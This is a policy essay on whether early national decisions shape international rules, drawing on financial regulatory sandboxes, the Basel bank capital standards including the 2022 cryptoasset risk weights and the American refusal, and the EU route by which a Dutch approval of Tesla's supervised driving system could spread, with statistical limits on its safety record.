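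In a policy tournament, the reward for going first is that a country's own rule becomes everyone's. Callander and Harstad argue that this reward leads countries to produce evidence, though it is also what people worried about lock-in fear. Much therefore depends on whether the evidence is honest. Both countries in the model see the true results, but a real government that hopes to have its rule adopted has a reason to publicise successes and say little about failures. The model also requires a central authority that can impose a policy. The EU can sometimes do that, but most bodies that write international standards cannot.

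### Regulatory sandboxes

Since 2016, financial regulators have run something close to the small supervised trial. That year Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its regulatory sandbox, in which selected firms test new products on real customers for a limited time, under fewer rules and closer supervision. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) covers 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, and the EU's AI Act now requires sandboxes for AI.

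Sandboxes are designed to be small and reversible. Regulators commonly cap the number of customers or transactions. The most common test period is one year, and about half of the regulators surveyed waive full licensing during the test but require it afterwards. In practice, sandbox supervision can continue after the test. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025), a law professor's review of the first ten years, describes Douglas Sarro's research on Canadian crypto trading platforms, which regulators kept supervising with sandbox tools long after the firms had nominally left. Although sandboxes are meant to reveal unfamiliar risks, Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on risks that resembled familiar ones from the securities business, or after customers had already been harmed.

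A trial's length also limits what it can detect. The American consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, tested Upstart's lending model by running the same loan applications through it and through a traditional model. Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers at interest rates 16% lower. The comparison was well designed, and defaults stayed under control over the following year. But repayment in good times is weak evidence of how borrowers will repay in a recession, and the World Bank noted in 2020 that the effect of the pandemic was still unknown.

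Most of the statistical research is about whether sandboxes help the firms in them. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used differences in when firms entered the British sandbox to estimate its effects. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. An earlier version (2020) found the largest gains among small and young firms, which investors know least about.

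Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are more sceptical that the sandbox benefits participants. They compared sandbox firms with start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms were larger, averaging 22 employees against 11, and raised capital in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. But they were no more likely to raise capital after entering than before, which suggests that the regulator had picked stronger firms. The fundraising sample contained only 38 sandbox firms, so the study could have missed a modest effect. They also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry over the following months, and more of them raised money.

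None of this is quite the right measure for the learning argument. Investors may back a sandbox firm because its product is good, because the regulator's selection looks like a stamp of approval, or because its legal position is clearer, and a harmful product could attract funds for any of these reasons. Allen points out that these studies do not show whether sandboxes have improved regulation or helped anyone besides the firms.

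The evidence on later rules is thinner and comes mostly from regulators themselves. CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) asked financial regulators whether their sandboxes and similar schemes, such as advice offices for new firms, had led to any change in regulation. Eleven said yes and 13 said no. CGAP, a group that works on access to finance for poor people, also looked at public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes. Its *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* found little sign of formal rule changes, though the effects might be informal or slow to appear. The public record deserves more weight than the regulators' answers, because regulators who run a sandbox have some interest in reporting that it was useful.

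A few individual cases support this view. Malaysia's central bank wanted to know whether banks could verify a new customer's identity online instead of in person. Seven banks and two technology firms tested ways of doing it, one of the first firms completed its trial in June 2019, and the central bank published draft requirements that December. In Thailand, eight financial institutions tested a standard QR code for payments in a regulatory sandbox in 2017, and five received approval to offer it to the public. In 2019 the Thai and Cambodian central banks agreed to make their systems work together. Of these cases, the Thai one comes closest to a national trial that contributed to a common rule across a border, but it concerned compatibility, which both countries wanted anyway, rather than how much safety to require.

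Even where a rule did change, the trial may not have been the cause. Some of the officials the World Bank interviewed credited open conversation with firms, which a regulator can have without waiving any rules. Singapore's regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of the applications were either withdrawn or allowed to proceed without a sandbox. Apparently, many regulatory questions can be settled through discussion rather than a trial. But the sandbox record provides little evidence about harms that appear only in use.

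Allen doubts that the knowledge is representative or that regulators will share it. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn nothing from firms that already comply with the rules, or from those that insist the rules do not apply to them. A regulator that has picked a firm also wants it to do well, and may be reluctant to tell other regulators about its problems. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, made the most direct attempt to share trials across borders. In October 2020 it invited firms to test products in several countries at once, but each firm had to satisfy every country's entry criteria separately. Thirty-eight firms applied, nine passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. By 2025 the network had not run a second round.

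## The view that market size and procedure matter more than who goes first: bank capital rules

A third group of scholars doubts that it matters much which country goes first, which the arguments about lock-in and evidence both assume. They think a common rule mostly reflects what the largest markets want, and that the procedure of the body that writes it determines how well other countries can resist. A small country that approves a product early has little to offer other countries or threaten them with, while a large country can act late and still make them adapt.

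Bank capital rules are a good test of this view because the procedure for writing them has stayed much the same, while the countries with the largest financial centres have changed what they want. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee has written the common rules for it by agreement since the 1980s. In 1987 the United States and Britain pushed the Committee towards stricter rules, but in 2025, according to press reports, both refused to apply a strict rule that it had already agreed.

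### Strict rules that travel with the product

Congress has long allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. In 1990 it raised the national limits to roughly California's level and let California go further again. The political scientist David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called this upward pull the California effect. Carmakers met California's limits so they could sell there, and once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. Some gained from stricter limits elsewhere, and German carmakers that already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers supported strict European limits in the 1980s, while French and Italian makers of smaller cars opposed them.

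Anu Bradford, a law professor, described the European version in *The Brussels Effect*, a 2012 article that became a book in 2020. Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can export its rules without negotiating if it has a large market, enough expertise to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. What it regulates must also be unable to move elsewhere, which is true of consumers but much less true of capital. Finally, firms must find it cheaper to make one version for the whole world than several.

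An example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose a firm sells in one strict market that it cannot afford to leave, and also sells 40 units a year elsewhere. The strict version costs 6 more per unit, and a second production line for a laxer version would cost 300 a year. Selling the strict version everywhere adds 240 a year, so the firm does that, and buyers in lax countries get the stricter product. If it sold 80 units elsewhere, the added cost would be 480, so it would build the second line. If the versions differed only in software and the second cost 10 a year to maintain, the firm would produce a laxer one for as few as two customers.

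Vogel and Bradford wrote about requirements, but an approval is a permission, and permissions spread differently. Firms can sell cars that meet strict limits in countries with lax ones, but not the reverse. If a small country approves a product that stricter countries would reject, most firms will still design for the large strict markets. A large country's approval matters more, because firms may earn enough there to ignore the strict market. The strict market's government then has to explain to its citizens why they can't buy the product.

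Labour standards are a harder test because customs officers cannot tell from a finished product how it was made. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) studied 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stronger laws themselves, another instance of the California effect, but the association was weaker for employers' actual practices. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) looked at 135 countries over 18 years and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. This happened more in enforcement than in law, and most in countries whose standards were already low.

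Both results can be true, since trade with strict countries may improve the text of the law while competition with lax ones weakens how it is applied. Countries can also change in step because the same recession hits them all, and statistical controls probably don't remove that effect entirely. Still, a study of statutes alone would have missed most of the decline.

### Great powers and financial centres

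Daniel Drezner emphasizes governments in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). The United States and the European Union have the largest internal markets, so other countries need access to those markets more than to any others. Drezner argues that agreement between these great powers is both necessary and sufficient for an effective international rule. If they agree and other countries object, a club of rich states writes the rule and presses the rest to accept it. If they disagree, each recruits allies for its own version, producing rival standards. If they disagree with each other and with most other countries, governments may sign what Drezner calls a sham standard, which nobody enforces.

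Procedure matters in Drezner's account, but less than power, because powerful states can take a subject to whichever body suits them. This is hard to reconcile with Mattli and Büthe's finding that influence in ISO and the IEC does not simply follow economic power. The disagreement may come from who negotiates. Firms and engineers write product standards in committees where early preparation helps, while Drezner's cases mostly involve governments that can close a market.

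Beth Simmons's study of capital markets, *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), treats the dominant financial centre's rule as given. What happens next depends on whether other countries have a reason to copy the rule and whether the centre suffers if they don't. Both conditions apply strongly to bank capital, because lenders and customers trust a bank that meets the leading centres' standard, and a thinly capitalised foreign bank can spread its losses to New York. With money laundering, however, a country can profit from staying lax, so the leading centres have to use pressure.

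The accounts give different forecasts for an early approval.

| | A small country approves early | A large country approves early |
|---|---|---|
| **Vogel, Bradford** | Firms go on designing for the large strict markets | Its rule spreads only if it is stricter than the others |
| **Drezner** | The great powers ignore it | A common rule follows if the other great powers agree, and rival rules if they do not |
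| **Simmons** | The leading centres ignore it, or press for its reversal if it harms them | Others copy it if markets reward them for doing so |
| **Competition over labour standards** | Close competitors may loosen enforcement | Many competitors may loosen enforcement |

None of these forecasts depends much on the date of the approval. Under the lock-in view, the first rule would have an advantage no matter who wrote it.

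### How the United States and Britain got the 1988 Basel agreement

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, and several large American banks had lent far more to Latin America than they could afford to lose. Congress, facing a request for more money for the International Monetary Fund, passed a law in 1983 requiring regulators to set minimum capital levels and encourage other countries to raise theirs. American bankers objected that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held less capital and so could lend more cheaply. The Basel Committee had begun work on a common measure, but its members could not agree on what should count as capital.

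On 8 January 1987 the American bank regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal without the rest. It sorted assets into classes by risk and required more capital against the riskier ones. The Bank of England had worked this way since 1980, while the Americans had been using a flat ratio of capital to total assets. That December the Committee published a similar proposal, and in July 1988 it settled the final version, now called Basel I. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

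The bilateral accord broke a deadlock in less than a year. In the best-known explanation, *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) argues that American politicians faced voters who were angry about bank rescues and banks that feared foreign competition, and that they satisfied both groups by imposing costs on Japanese banks. Japan would have preferred no agreement, but it signed because refusing could now mean that its banks were excluded from New York and London.

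Suppose, using invented payoffs, that Japan got 5 before the accord, would get 3 under a common standard, and would get 1 if its banks lost access to the two centres. Unlike the agreement that both countries want in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the common standard leaves Japan worse off than before, but Japan accepts it because 3 is more than 1. Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls this go-it-alone power, which a few states have when they can act together and so remove the option that the others liked best.

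Going first was part of the method, but it worked because of which countries did it. If Belgium and Luxembourg had announced a joint capital standard in January 1987, Japan would have had no reason to hurry. The order of events does seem to have shaped the form of the rule. Basel I sorted assets into risk classes much as the British had been doing for years, although several other European supervisors also weighted assets by risk, so the Committee might have chosen this approach anyway.

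Other scholars dispute the motive. Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) attributes the accord more to regulators' shared worry about the safety of the banking system, which American and British leadership turned into an agreement. David Andrew Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) also focuses on regulators, arguing that they seek international rules when they have to restore confidence at home but cannot tighten alone without hurting their own banks. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) provides evidence against the view that the accord took wealth from Japan. It found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32% relative to the market around the announcements, while investors in other countries' banks saw no significant gain.

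Wagster's result weakens the claim that the accord achieved a transfer, but it does not show that American politicians weren't trying for one. Japan had also won a valuable concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital while Japanese share prices were soaring. When the market fell after 1989, much of that capital disappeared.

The concession made Basel I looser in one respect than its two sponsors wanted, but it was still stricter than the rules most members had before. Patricia Jackson and colleagues (1999) found in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* that the average ratio at major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though they were cautious about how much of the rise to attribute to the agreement. Banks also learned to shift risk into forms that the formula barely counted. More than 100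 countries eventually adopted the standard, most of them without a seat on the Committee. Hardly any had been threatened with exclusion, which favours Simmons's explanation that markets reward banks for meeting the leading centres' rule.

### What a 1,250% risk weight means

Thirty-four years later, in December 2022, the Committee agreed another strict rule, this time without the support of the largest financial centre. The standard covers banks' holdings of cryptoassets, which are digital tokens such as bitcoin, including stablecoins, whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. According to Caixin Global's *Singapore Delays Adoption of Global Standard on Bank Crypto Exposure* (2025), the standard divides cryptoassets into two groups and puts a risk weight of up to 1,250% on the riskier one, which includes bitcoin and most stablecoins.

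A risk weight scales the value of an asset before the 8% minimum applies:

capital required = value of the asset × risk weight × 8%

For an ordinary company loan of 100 with a weight of 100%, the required capital is 100 × 1 × 0.08 = 8. For 100 of bitcoin with a weight of 1,250%, it is 100 × 12.5 × 0.08 = 100. The 1,250% weight is 1 divided by 0.08, so at the 8% minimum shareholders must fund the whole holding. Most banks must keep a further buffer of at least 2.5%, which raises the requirement to about 131, more than the bank could lose if bitcoin became worthless.

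This makes holding the asset expensive. Suppose shareholders want a return of 10% a year and borrowed money costs the bank 4%. Funding the company loan costs 8 × 10% + 92 × 4% = 4.48 a year, and funding the bitcoin costs 10. A bank that keeps stablecoins to make payments for its customers would have the same funding cost of 10, and may earn nothing on the coins.

The standard also limits a bank's total holdings of riskier cryptoassets. According to *Capital Standards for Digital Asset Activities* (2026), a letter from six Republican senators, once these holdings exceed 2% of the bank's core capital, all of them receive the full weight and the bank gets no credit for hedging. A bank that owned $100 of bitcoin and had sold $95 of bitcoin futures would lose roughly $5 if the price fell to zero, but above the limit it would need capital for the full $100.

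The senators call the weight a de facto ban. They argue that regulators designed it for opaque slices of securitised debt, and that bitcoin's risks, though large, can be measured because bitcoin trades continuously around the world. Critics have a stronger case on stablecoins, because a bank needs no risk-based capital to hold a three-month US Treasury bill but may need 100 of capital for every 100 of a stablecoin backed entirely by such bills.

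The Committee also had some reasons for caution. A stablecoin holder relies on the issuer, its bankers and its software as well as the Treasury bills. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC briefly fell to about 88 cents because part of its reserves was in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. And if shareholders fund the whole of a speculative holding, depositors can't lose money on it. But none of this shows that 1,250% is the right risk weight for every stablecoin. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Boom Might Spur Review of Rules, Basel Chair Says* (2025) reports that the Committee's chair, Erik Thedéen, told a conference in Washington that stablecoins were "not the focal point" when policymakers drew up the rules in 2022.

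### The GENIUS Act and the American refusal

The standard's difficulties began before any large country had publicly rejected it. In May 2024 the Basel Committee announced that its oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, had postponed the start date by a year, to 1 January 2026. In July the Committee tightened the criteria that a stablecoin must meet to avoid the strictest treatment (Basel Committee, 2024).

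The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law, was enacted on 18 July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) summarises its terms. Issuers need approval from a federal or state regulator, and an application is approved automatically if a federal regulator does not act on it within 120 days. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits and short-dated Treasury bills, for every dollar of stablecoins, and they may not pay interest to holders. Regulators must write capital rules for issuers, but the law exempts issuers from the capital standards for banks. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memorandum *GENIUS Act Enacted* (2025).

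The act sets up a national approval scheme for a product that the Committee had already made very expensive for banks to hold. It does not contradict the Committee on that point, because its capital provisions apply to issuers and the 1,250% weight applies to banks that own the coins. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, did contradict the Committee in November 2025, when she said that the United States would not adopt the weights, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman seeks level field for banks on digital assets*. Bowman wanted banks to be able to compete with firms outside the banking system, and said of the 1,250% weight that "it's just not realistic".

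In August 2025 several financial trade associations also asked the Committee to pause the standard and consider redesigning it (*BCBS Cryptoasset Exposures Standard*, 2025, published by the futures industry body FIA). By the end of October, regulators were discussing an overhaul after what Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) called a "US-led pushback". On 19 November Thedéen told the *Financial Times* that the growth of stablecoins called for a different approach and that agreement would be hard because regulators held different views. PYMNTS's *Basel Chair Calls for New Crypto Rules for Banks*, which relayed the interview, reported that the United States and Britain had refused to enact the rules. Also on 19 November, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard.

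Britain has declined to adopt the international text but has kept that text's capital requirement for the riskiest cryptoassets. In a 2026 letter to banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the British bank supervisor, kept its conservative approach. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA Dear CEO letter on prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*, the PRA still expects a 100% capital requirement for cryptoassets with no backing, so a bank needs 100 of capital for 100 of bitcoin, the same as under the 1,250% weight. The PRA's own rules remain the main source of requirements, with the Basel standard as a guide. The PRA had set out the same 100% figure in 2022, as Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes Dear CEO letter on the prudential treatment of tokenised assets* (2026) notes, but the newer letter leaves more room for judgement about cryptoassets with less risky features.

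American regulators have not announced an equivalent figure. The senators wrote in May 2026 to ask them to begin work on a new capital framework for digital assets, which suggests that little had been done by then. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Bowman also defended departures from Basel rules unrelated to crypto, and said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", it would be questionable whether the United States should take part. The largest departure, by Bowman's account, makes American rules stricter, because it stops banks from using their own models to calculate credit risk and so gives them higher capital charges than their foreign competitors.

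### Smaller places and early adopters

El Salvador's experience helps to separate the effect of market size from that of timing. Its legislature voted in June 2021 to make bitcoin legal tender, before any common rule covered the asset. That same week the Committee published its first proposal for a 1,250% risk weight on assets of this kind, and it kept the weight in the final standard eighteen months later. In January 2025, after agreeing a loan with the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador made it voluntary for businesses to accept bitcoin. A small country's early approval did not prevent a strict rule, and the country later partly reversed its decision under outside pressure, much as Simmons's account would predict.

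Singapore is also small, but it is a major financial centre and had planned to apply the standard. When its central bank consulted on the rules, respondents supported the framework but warned that moving before other jurisdictions would invite regulatory arbitrage, with business shifting to places with lighter rules. Fintech News Singapore reports that the central bank then delayed the rules until at least 2027 and said it would keep watching what other regulators did. This is the closest the episode came to a race to the bottom, though nobody has shown that any business moved.

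Hong Kong and the European Union moved sooner. According to a report on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, which is not the strongest source, Hong Kong was to apply its version of the standard from January 2026, and the EU brought in parts of it from January 2025. If going first gave a rule much influence, these adoptions should have made it harder for others to delay, and there is no sign that they did. The EU also has a very large market, which is a problem for the view that market size alone decides whose rules spread. Bradford's conditions help explain why. The EU can require strict treatment of cryptoassets on its own banks' books, but the assets and the customers can go elsewhere, and an American bank can follow American rules at home.

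The explanation that the Committee was simply learning is harder to dismiss. Stablecoins grew quickly after 2022, and a rule written with bitcoin in mind may fit them badly. If so, some loosening would be a sensible correction that American pressure only sped up. The scope of the changes could help settle the question. The new evidence would easily justify a revision limited to well-backed stablecoins, but a much lower risk weight for bitcoin would be harder to justify, because bitcoin itself has changed less than the American government's attitude to it.

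### Where the review stands

The Basel Committee is reviewing its standard for banks' cryptoasset exposures but has not decided on any revision. In February 2026 it noted progress and promised an update later in the year (Basel Committee, 2026). Its oversight body endorsed the review in March (Basel Committee, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026), and in May the Committee again promised an update by the end of the year (Basel Committee, 2026). On 3 December it announced that the review was continuing and that the update would come in the first quarter of 2027, according to a Japanese news report (FinWave Japan, *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期*, 2026). The announcement did not identify the parts under review.

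The standard's requirements have not changed since July 2024, and its implementation date was 1 January 2026. So far, this case fits the pattern of a national decision weakening a standard in practice, because the largest financial centre does not apply the rule and others are waiting. Implementation was also delayed, but the American law cannot have caused the first postponement, which came fourteen months before it. It is not yet clear whether the text itself will be changed to require less.

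Market size explains most of this better than timing does. The international crypto standard came first by more than two and a half years, but that did not protect it. The Committee had fewer members in 1988 and no more legal authority than it has now, yet its rule that year spread around the world because New York and London wanted it. In Drezner's terms, the crypto standard now lies somewhere between rival standards and a sham standard. Something similar may be happening to other parts of the Basel rules, such as the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Wilkes (2026) writes in *Europe's next chore* that the US rejection of the floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

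Two episodes in one field can't establish a general rule, and the United States was on the winning side in the first and may well be in the second. They also leave a role for timing. The GENIUS Act came after the 2022 standard but will come before any revised one, and it already limits what American regulators can require. Under the Act, *119th Congress Public Law 27*, they may not make a banking group hold more capital for its own stablecoin issuer than the issuer itself must hold, and they must set the issuer's requirement no higher than the issuer needs to keep operating. If the Committee asks for more than that, American regulators will be unable to apply its rule unless Congress changes the law.

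## Is the first approval written into the later rule? Driver assistance and automated driving

If member states backed the Dutch approval of Tesla's system, European vehicle law would require the European Commission to propose amending a UN regulation. The GENIUS Act limits what American regulators can accept from Basel, but it doesn't require anyone to press its terms on other countries.

That duty does not determine whether the UN text ends up weaker. Tesla has had to tighten its system to persuade other governments, but it still goes well beyond what the UN regulation allows. An earlier UN rule, on cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic, began stricter than the German law that came before it and became looser two years later, for reasons that had little to do with who approved first.

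### From a national approval to a UN amendment

The procedure is in Articles 39 and 40 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the main EU law on approving vehicles. Article 39, *Exemptions for new technologies or new concepts*, covers products that cannot comply with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain to a national authority why its technology cannot comply, describe the consequences for safety and the environment, and supply test results proving that the technology protects people at least as well as those rules do. If the manufacturer does all this, the authority has to grant the approval, subject to the Commission's authorisation. The authority cannot refuse a safe technology on the ground that the public would be better off without it.

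While the Commission decides, the authority may issue a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country. It must promptly send the Commission and the other member states a file with the explanations and test results. Any other state may then accept the provisional approval by writing to the first authority. The accepting state does not have to test anything, so legally this is recognition, though a cautious state can study the file first.

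The Commission can authorise the approval for the whole EU only with the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which officials from the member states vote. At least 55% of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must be in favour. The Commission can add restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles. An authorised approval lasts at least 36 months.

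If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. The six months start only with a formal refusal, so a postponed vote leaves every national approval in force. Cars built under the provisional approval before it ends may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. This makes sense for a headlamp, but less obviously for software that the manufacturer can change overnight.

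If the Commission says yes, Article 40 immediately obliges it to adapt the rules. In Tesla's case, those rules are in UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible.

The Commission only has to propose the amendment. The countries that apply UN vehicle regulations then vote on it, and it needs four fifths of the votes cast to pass. The EU votes for all 27 of its members, so it could pass an amendment alone only if no more than 33 countries voted. Britain and Japan have already asked for a pause in the work on Regulation 171 while countries gain experience with the systems it now allows, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*.

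The exemption could continue despite a deadlock at the UN, because the country that granted the first approval can ask the Commission to extend it. The EU could then rely on the exemption for years while the UN text stayed unchanged.

Ford used this procedure before Tesla. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. EU rules now allow hands-free motorway driving in general, so it no longer needs an exemption. Ford's exemption may have helped bring about this change, or the UN committee may have been moving towards it anyway.

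### How the Dutch tested Tesla's system

Tesla marketed the system in Europe as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until October 2026, when it changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving. The company approached RDW in late 2024, and the assessment took about 18 months. RDW published the fullest public account, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, in June 2026 after a debate in the Dutch parliament. RDW tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city streets and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system.

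RDW compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas without it that met European safety rules. This design is sensible because it keeps the make and age of the car roughly constant. Its weakness is that people in test vehicles probably watch the road more carefully than owners do after a month of hands-free commuting. RDW has not published the results of the comparison.

The car's sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If not, the car warns the driver, and if the inattention continues, it temporarily locks the system. In April RDW credited this monitoring with making the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June it called the system "at least as safe" as the others.

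The weaker claim may be enough for Article 39, which requires only equivalence. But it offers limited reassurance, because it is unclear whether the other systems make driving safer. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. Jennifer Homendy, the head of the US National Transportation Safety Board, came to a similar conclusion in March 2026 after an investigation into two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. She described such systems as primarily "convenience features".

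### What 24 million kilometres can show

By mid-June, according to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define a relevant incident or say whether the system was switched on for all of that distance. That is about 600 kilometres per car in just over nine weeks, roughly a quarter of what a typical Dutch car covers in that time. The 24 million kilometres may therefore include only driving with the system on, or many owners may have received the software late.

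Suppose that the system was on throughout and that RDW would have counted every serious crash. If a kind of harm happens at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 24 million kilometres is

P(none) = e^(−24,000,000 × *r*)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when 24,000,000 × *r* is about 3. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate that fits a clean record is therefore 3 divided by 24 million, or one event per 8 million kilometres. The Dutch roll-out is good evidence against any fault that causes a serious crash more often than that. By the same calculation, the 1.8 million kilometres of data from before the approval could rule out only harms more frequent than one per 600,000 kilometres.

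Deaths are much rarer. About 700 people die on Dutch roads each year, and motor vehicles cover roughly 140 billion kilometres, so there is about one death per 200 million kilometres. The table shows how likely a record with no deaths would be if the system were safer or more dangerous than that average.

| Death rate compared with the Dutch average | Expected deaths in 24 million km | Chance of no deaths |
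|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.06 | 94% |
| The same | 0.12 | 89% |
| Twice | 0.24 | 79% |
| Ten times | 1.2 | 30% |
| Twenty-five times | 3 | 5% |

A system ten times as deadly as ordinary Dutch traffic would still have had a 30% chance of causing no deaths that spring. The comparison also makes the system look somewhat safer than it should, because the Dutch total includes many cyclists who died in accidents that involved no car.

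To show with 95% confidence that the system is no deadlier than average, RDW would need 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of those first weeks, the Dutch cars would take more than four years to drive that far. If the cars in other countries together drove four times as far as the Dutch cars and the regulators pooled their data, it would take less than a year. But an average system would cause about three deaths over that distance, so it would almost always fail this test. Only a system much safer than average would be likely to pass.

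Events short of a crash are more informative. If drivers had to take over, say, once every 500 kilometres, 24 million kilometres would yield 48,000 cases, enough to find out which junctions or weather conditions confuse the software. RDW may well have such data, since it has required Tesla to report every month instead of every year, but the public does not. *Pas d'incidents pertinents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW announced at the end of November that there had still been no relevant incident requiring it to step in. RDW gave no new total for kilometres driven and no figure for how often drivers had intervened, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). If the cars had kept up the pace of the spring, they would have covered about 84 million kilometres by then. That would lower the upper bound to one event per 28 million kilometres, still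 about seven times the average Dutch death rate.

For deaths, then, the Dutch roll-out is still too small a trial to detect the harm.

### Tesla's statistics and the confidential file

*Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, published by Reuters in June, drew on correspondence obtained through public-records requests. In November 2024 Tesla sent RDW a link to its own safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, Tesla sent Swedish regulators a presentation claiming that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

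The researchers Reuters consulted called these figures highly misleading. Tesla counted only crashes that set off its cars' airbags, but compared them with a national rate that included much milder accidents. Suppose two cars crash equally often and airbags go off in one crash in four. Counting only airbag crashes for one car and all crashes for the other makes the first look four times as safe. Tesla also compared its cars with American cars that were much older on average. The estimate of lives saved assumed that Teslas using FSD would replace every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

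RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims and does its own tests. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, conceded that people could doubt Tesla's claim but said that it had played no part in the assessment, as ANP reported in *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). He also refused to pause or reopen the approval, as Gore-Langton reported in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). RDW's position is plausible because Norway's road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, told Reuters that they differed from the statistics on Tesla's website. The authority also told drivers that Tesla's figures made the system look safer than the regulators' data did.

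If so, the misleading figures did not decide the Dutch case, but they may have influenced others. A Greek regulator said Greece wanted to approve the system because data from across the Atlantic showed a very large drop in accidents. The ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla. Tesla owners also wrote to Norwegian officials, quoting the company's figures.

Outsiders cannot check the better evidence because it is confidential. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported in August that RDW had declined to explain how it evaluated its safety tests, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information. Tesla had pressed for secrecy from late 2024, and in April 2025 a Tesla employee told RDW that the company could not provide more information until it was clear how RDW would withhold a particular document. RDW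 says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six countries, including Germany and Denmark, also declined to release data.

Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at Leeds who has helped develop European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why details of the tests and the system's performance could not be public. RDW did not explain how a summary of its test results could reveal commercially valuable information. Under Article 39, other governments receive the file, which does not happen with many early approvals. But the public and independent researchers have to rely on the regulators' account of what is in it.

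ETSC has also asked why Europe should authorise the system while American regulators are investigating it. One investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights, and the other concerns whether the system detects when its cameras cannot see properly. RDW answers that the two versions are not comparable because European cars run different software. This is a fair reply, but by the same reasoning, favourable American evidence such as Tesla's safety statistics cannot be applied to European cars either.

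### How the terms changed before a vote

Four days after the Dutch decision, Tesla was lobbying Swedish officials, who had not yet seen any documentation, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Tesla also asked Estonia and Finland to recognise the Dutch approval. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* records the first acceptances, in May.

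By late November, twelve EU countries, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. Prior (2026), in *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, lists the other eleven as Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. All but Italy are fairly small. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, puts the twelve countries' share of the EU's population at about 28.7%. They are three short of the number of states required and more than 36 percentage points short of the required share of the population.

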